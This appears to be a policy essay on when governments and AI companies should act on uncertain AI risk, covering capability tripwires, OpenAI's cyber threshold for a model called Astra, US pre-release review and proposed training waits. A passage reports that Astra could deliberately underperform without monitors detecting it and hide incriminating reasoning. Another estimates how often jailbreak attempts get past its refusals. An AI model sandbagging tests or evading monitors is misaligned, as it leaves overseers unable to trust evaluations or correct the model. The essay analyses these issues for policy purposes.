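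Nobody knows *M*. Someone who counts human extinction as a possible result can make *M* a million times *F*, which lowers the threshold to one in a million, and almost any suspicion will exceed that. Sarma and colleagues warn that this kind of reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify nearly any amount of spending on precautions. The rule is still useful for comparing measures, because people who disagree must say whether they differ about the probability, *M* or *F*.

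### What a false alarm costs

People who oppose early action usually think others underestimate *F*. Part of *F* is the cost of complying with rules, which weighs most on small companies. If every developer has to spend $2 million a year on tests and paperwork, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of its revenue, while one with $10 million spends 20%. Rules meant to restrain the largest companies can therefore protect them from competitors. Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have faced this criticism for supporting some regulation.

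Sarma and colleagues add that rules can hinder open-source development, which would leave more power with a few companies, and can restrict AI tools that defend computers as well as those that attack them. Rules may also discourage research, and the lost discoveries attract less attention than an accident because nobody can count them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia raised the same worry with commerce and technology ministers at a G20 meeting in September 2026, telling them that the worst outcome would be to be left behind. Huang has a financial interest in this argument because Nvidia sells the chips they would need to keep up, but many of the ministers nodded.

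False alarms also make the next warning easier to dismiss. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay did very little harm, but critics could then cite it whenever a company called a new system dangerous. A government that follows the 10% threshold has to expect many false alarms. It can protect its credibility somewhat by stating the odds in advance, since an official who says "there is a one in five chance" has not been proved wrong when nothing happens.

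These harms vary greatly with the measure. A duty to report test results does little harm if the danger turns out to be imaginary, while a ban on training larger models could do a great deal. The case against acting early is therefore a strong objection to drastic measures but a fairly weak one to preparation.

### Tripwires inside companies

One way to act on uncertain signals is to set a tripwire, a threshold fixed in advance that triggers an agreed response when crossed. This saves the time people would otherwise spend arguing about what a signal means, and it lets them settle the response before they have a product ready to sell.

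The leading AI companies have adopted thresholds of this kind for particular dangers, not for AGI. Some concern AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic's policy included a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its highest threshold for self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or a generation of model improvement in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI called the agent a leading indicator and the faster progress a lagging one. At four weeks a generation, the company would have gone through about three generations in the first three months, so the faster progress would be a very late warning.

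The best test of a tripwire so far involves cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework calls a model "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached this level. It announced this the next day and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It also began to monitor all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training.

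*Path to Astra* (2026) describes the further evidence that OpenAI then collected. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials run by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model in restricted form.

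The tripwire worked in an important respect, because OpenAI gained 25 days by acting when it could not rule out the danger instead of waiting until it was sure. Not all of the caution that summer was due to the threshold, since OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its most advanced training followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved other models.

But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. Those safeguards have gaps. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting past these refusals within eight tries. Astra has other layers of protection, including systems that watch for misuse, so getting past the refusals would not guarantee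 a successful attack. OpenAI also expects the safeguards to sometimes block legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems.

A tripwire also fails if a model can hide its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI saw this only when it told the model to evade monitoring, and on most measures Astra stayed within limits better than its predecessor. But a capability threshold works only if the model performs as well as it can during testing, and the monitors that check for this are becoming less reliable.

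Companies can also move a tripwire when it becomes inconvenient. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its power to control them. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The argument has some force, because a company that pauses alone bears all the losses from a false alarm and prevents only its own share of the danger. But every company in a race can make the same argument, so a tripwire that binds all of them is much more useful than several that companies set for themselves.

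Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments should rely on tripwires. AI has passed professional examinations, saturated tests meant to last for years, and gained users at record speed, yet policy "did not change dramatically in response to any single capability milestone." They think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their importance when AI reaches them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They would use indicators to prompt a policy review without committing anyone to a particular response.

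Their history is accurate, but nobody had attached a response to most of those milestones. No law required a response when AI passed a bar exam, so it isn't surprising that none followed. The Critical threshold did have a response attached, and OpenAI carried it out. Some laws also contain working tripwires. American states pay extra weeks of unemployment benefit when their unemployment figures pass a level fixed in law, without a politician having to declare a recession. This works because the figures are public and the government collects them itself, whereas the results of the tests that showed what Astra could do are neither public nor collected by the government.

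### What the government's review of Astra could do

The United States government examined Astra before its release. The review was based on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a secret test of cyber abilities to determine which models the order covers, and to design a review with the companies. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The period was 90 days in the draft order, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware).

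Officials presented the framework to the companies on 4 August, about two months after the order. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. Altman confirmed to Axios that the government had reviewed Astra, and said of the voluntary process that "we of course did it."

Officials can learn from a pre-release review that a model has a dangerous ability. They can then warn the operators of power grids and hospitals before the public has the model, and help choose which organisations get early access so that they can repair their systems.

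But the order states that nothing in its section on new models authorises a compulsory licence or approval, so the review could not have required OpenAI to submit Astra, change it or hold it back. The review also begins with a model's release, so it does little about models that a company uses only internally. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the government had requested no changes. Since the framework is private, outsiders can't tell whether officials tested Astra thoroughly and were satisfied or hardly tested it. Constantin adds that the European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

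Thirty days is also short. OpenAI, which built Astra and knew it better than anyone, took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to "meets the threshold" on one kind of danger. A government team that worked as fast would have five days left to act on its finding. The 90 days in the draft would have left more than two months.

The government can apply more pressure than the order suggests. In June Anthropic withdrew access to two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of what Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls a rare directive from the Commerce Department. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Such interventions can be very fast, but companies cannot predict them and the public cannot check the reasons for them. A published threshold with a known response would be fairer and would probably prompt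 more preparation.

### Different triggers for different policies

Much of the argument about when to act assumes that a single signal should trigger every response. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises suggest how badly this can go. In each exercise, participants face an acute crisis for American security or the economy that also signals the world is on its way to transformative AI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them in discussing what the crisis means and how to respond. Participants' advice varied greatly with their definition of AGI and how much warning they expected.

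One adviser may take "AGI" to mean a system that can automate AI research and want guards on the data centres, while another may take it to mean a system that can do most office jobs and want retraining schemes. Both could be giving good advice about different events. A president could avoid this confusion by asking about each milestone by name, as Toner recommends.

Sarma and colleagues therefore match each policy to its own trigger. Language models drafted their study and researchers checked it. The study synthesises other work, so the scheme is a considered judgement that they did not test.

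| Policy | When to act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a test demonstrates the dangerous ability | The ability can do harm before anyone sells it |
| Research, talent and infrastructure | Continuously | These take years to build, and stopping and restarting is costly |
| Support for workers | When jobs, wages or productivity visibly change | The effects can be measured, and the support can be adjusted to them |

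For security, they would plan for the earlier of the plausible dates, because being unprepared for a dangerous ability is far worse than building a testing team too soon. They add that once an ability has been demonstrated, officials also have to ask who gains from it, since an ability to find flaws in software may help defenders as much as attackers.

A government can wait for evidence before providing support for workers, but only if it has prepared that support in advance. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and room in the budget for larger unemployment payments all take years of legislative and administrative work. If a government starts this work only when job losses appear, people will go without help during the worst period.

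Under the decision rule, preparing can have a much lower threshold than acting. Suppose setting up a benefit scheme costs $1 billion if nobody ever needs it and saves $24 billion if they do. The threshold for setting it up is 1/25, or 4%. Suppose also that paying the benefits needlessly would cost $20 billion, while failing to pay them when people need them would do $30 billion of harm. The threshold for paying is then 20/50, or 40%. A government that puts the chance of mass job losses at 19%, or even 5%, should therefore set up the scheme now but not start paying benefits.

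Some measures are worth taking almost regardless of how likely AGI is. The executive order of June 2026 told agencies to strengthen their computer systems and to set up a clearing house that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs. Hospitals and banks benefit from this even if AI progress stops tomorrow, because human criminals exploit software flaws too. Sarma and colleagues count government expertise in testing AI among such measures.

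This approach is the most sensible of the three answers for governments with limited information, but its categories overlap. A model that can run a company's computer network is both a security problem and a threat to jobs. The plan for workers also assumes that jobs disappear over years. If AI replaced a large share of office workers within a few months, retraining would not help much, because there might be no comparable jobs to train for. The security trigger works only if officials can test models before release, and under the present American order they need the companies' consent to do so.

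### Buying time

Others would slow AI down so that evidence and policy can catch up. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause, but in November he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their laboratories, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

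The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor, so its effect depends on how fast that loop is running. Suppose that four more generations of models separate today's systems from the point of no return. If each generation takes six months, that point is two years away, and four waits of 60 to 90 days add 8 to 12 months, which lengthens the time by a third to a half. If each generation takes only two months, the point is eight months away, and the same waits at least double the time. With the waits in place, a company could get through at most about four to six much stronger generations a year, however good AI became at research.

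An extra 8 to 12 months is about as long as California took to pass its law and bring it into force, but far less than the EU needed for the AI Act. The gain would be smaller than 8 to 12 months, because researchers could keep working with the previous model and build data centres during each wait.

A company could avoid the wait for "much stronger" models by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the one before. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait, but they would then need a reliable scale of ability, and researchers disagree about which existing scales to trust. Someone would also have to know the day a company's staff began using a model. Evaluators inside the laboratory could find this out, so the wait depends on that part of Amodei's plan.

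*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. Anthropic does have a stake in the rules, and small companies would find it harder to afford outside testing and resident evaluators. The objection is weaker against the wait itself, because the wait would hurt the company with the strongest model most. A company whose new model is little stronger than its last would have nothing to hold back.

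Other critics go further and want an international agreement to slow AI down. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands one. Amodei's law would be American, so it would not bind companies elsewhere, and each wait would give them up to three months to catch up. It would still address the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise to pause, because Anthropic's American rivals would have to wait too.

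A wait also helps only if people use the time well. When OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, it isolated its training systems, restricted their network access and expanded its monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August, once new safety requirements were in place. If a law set only the number of days, a company could leave its model idle for 90 days and then carry on as before. The law should therefore also list the tests that the model has to pass before the wait can end.
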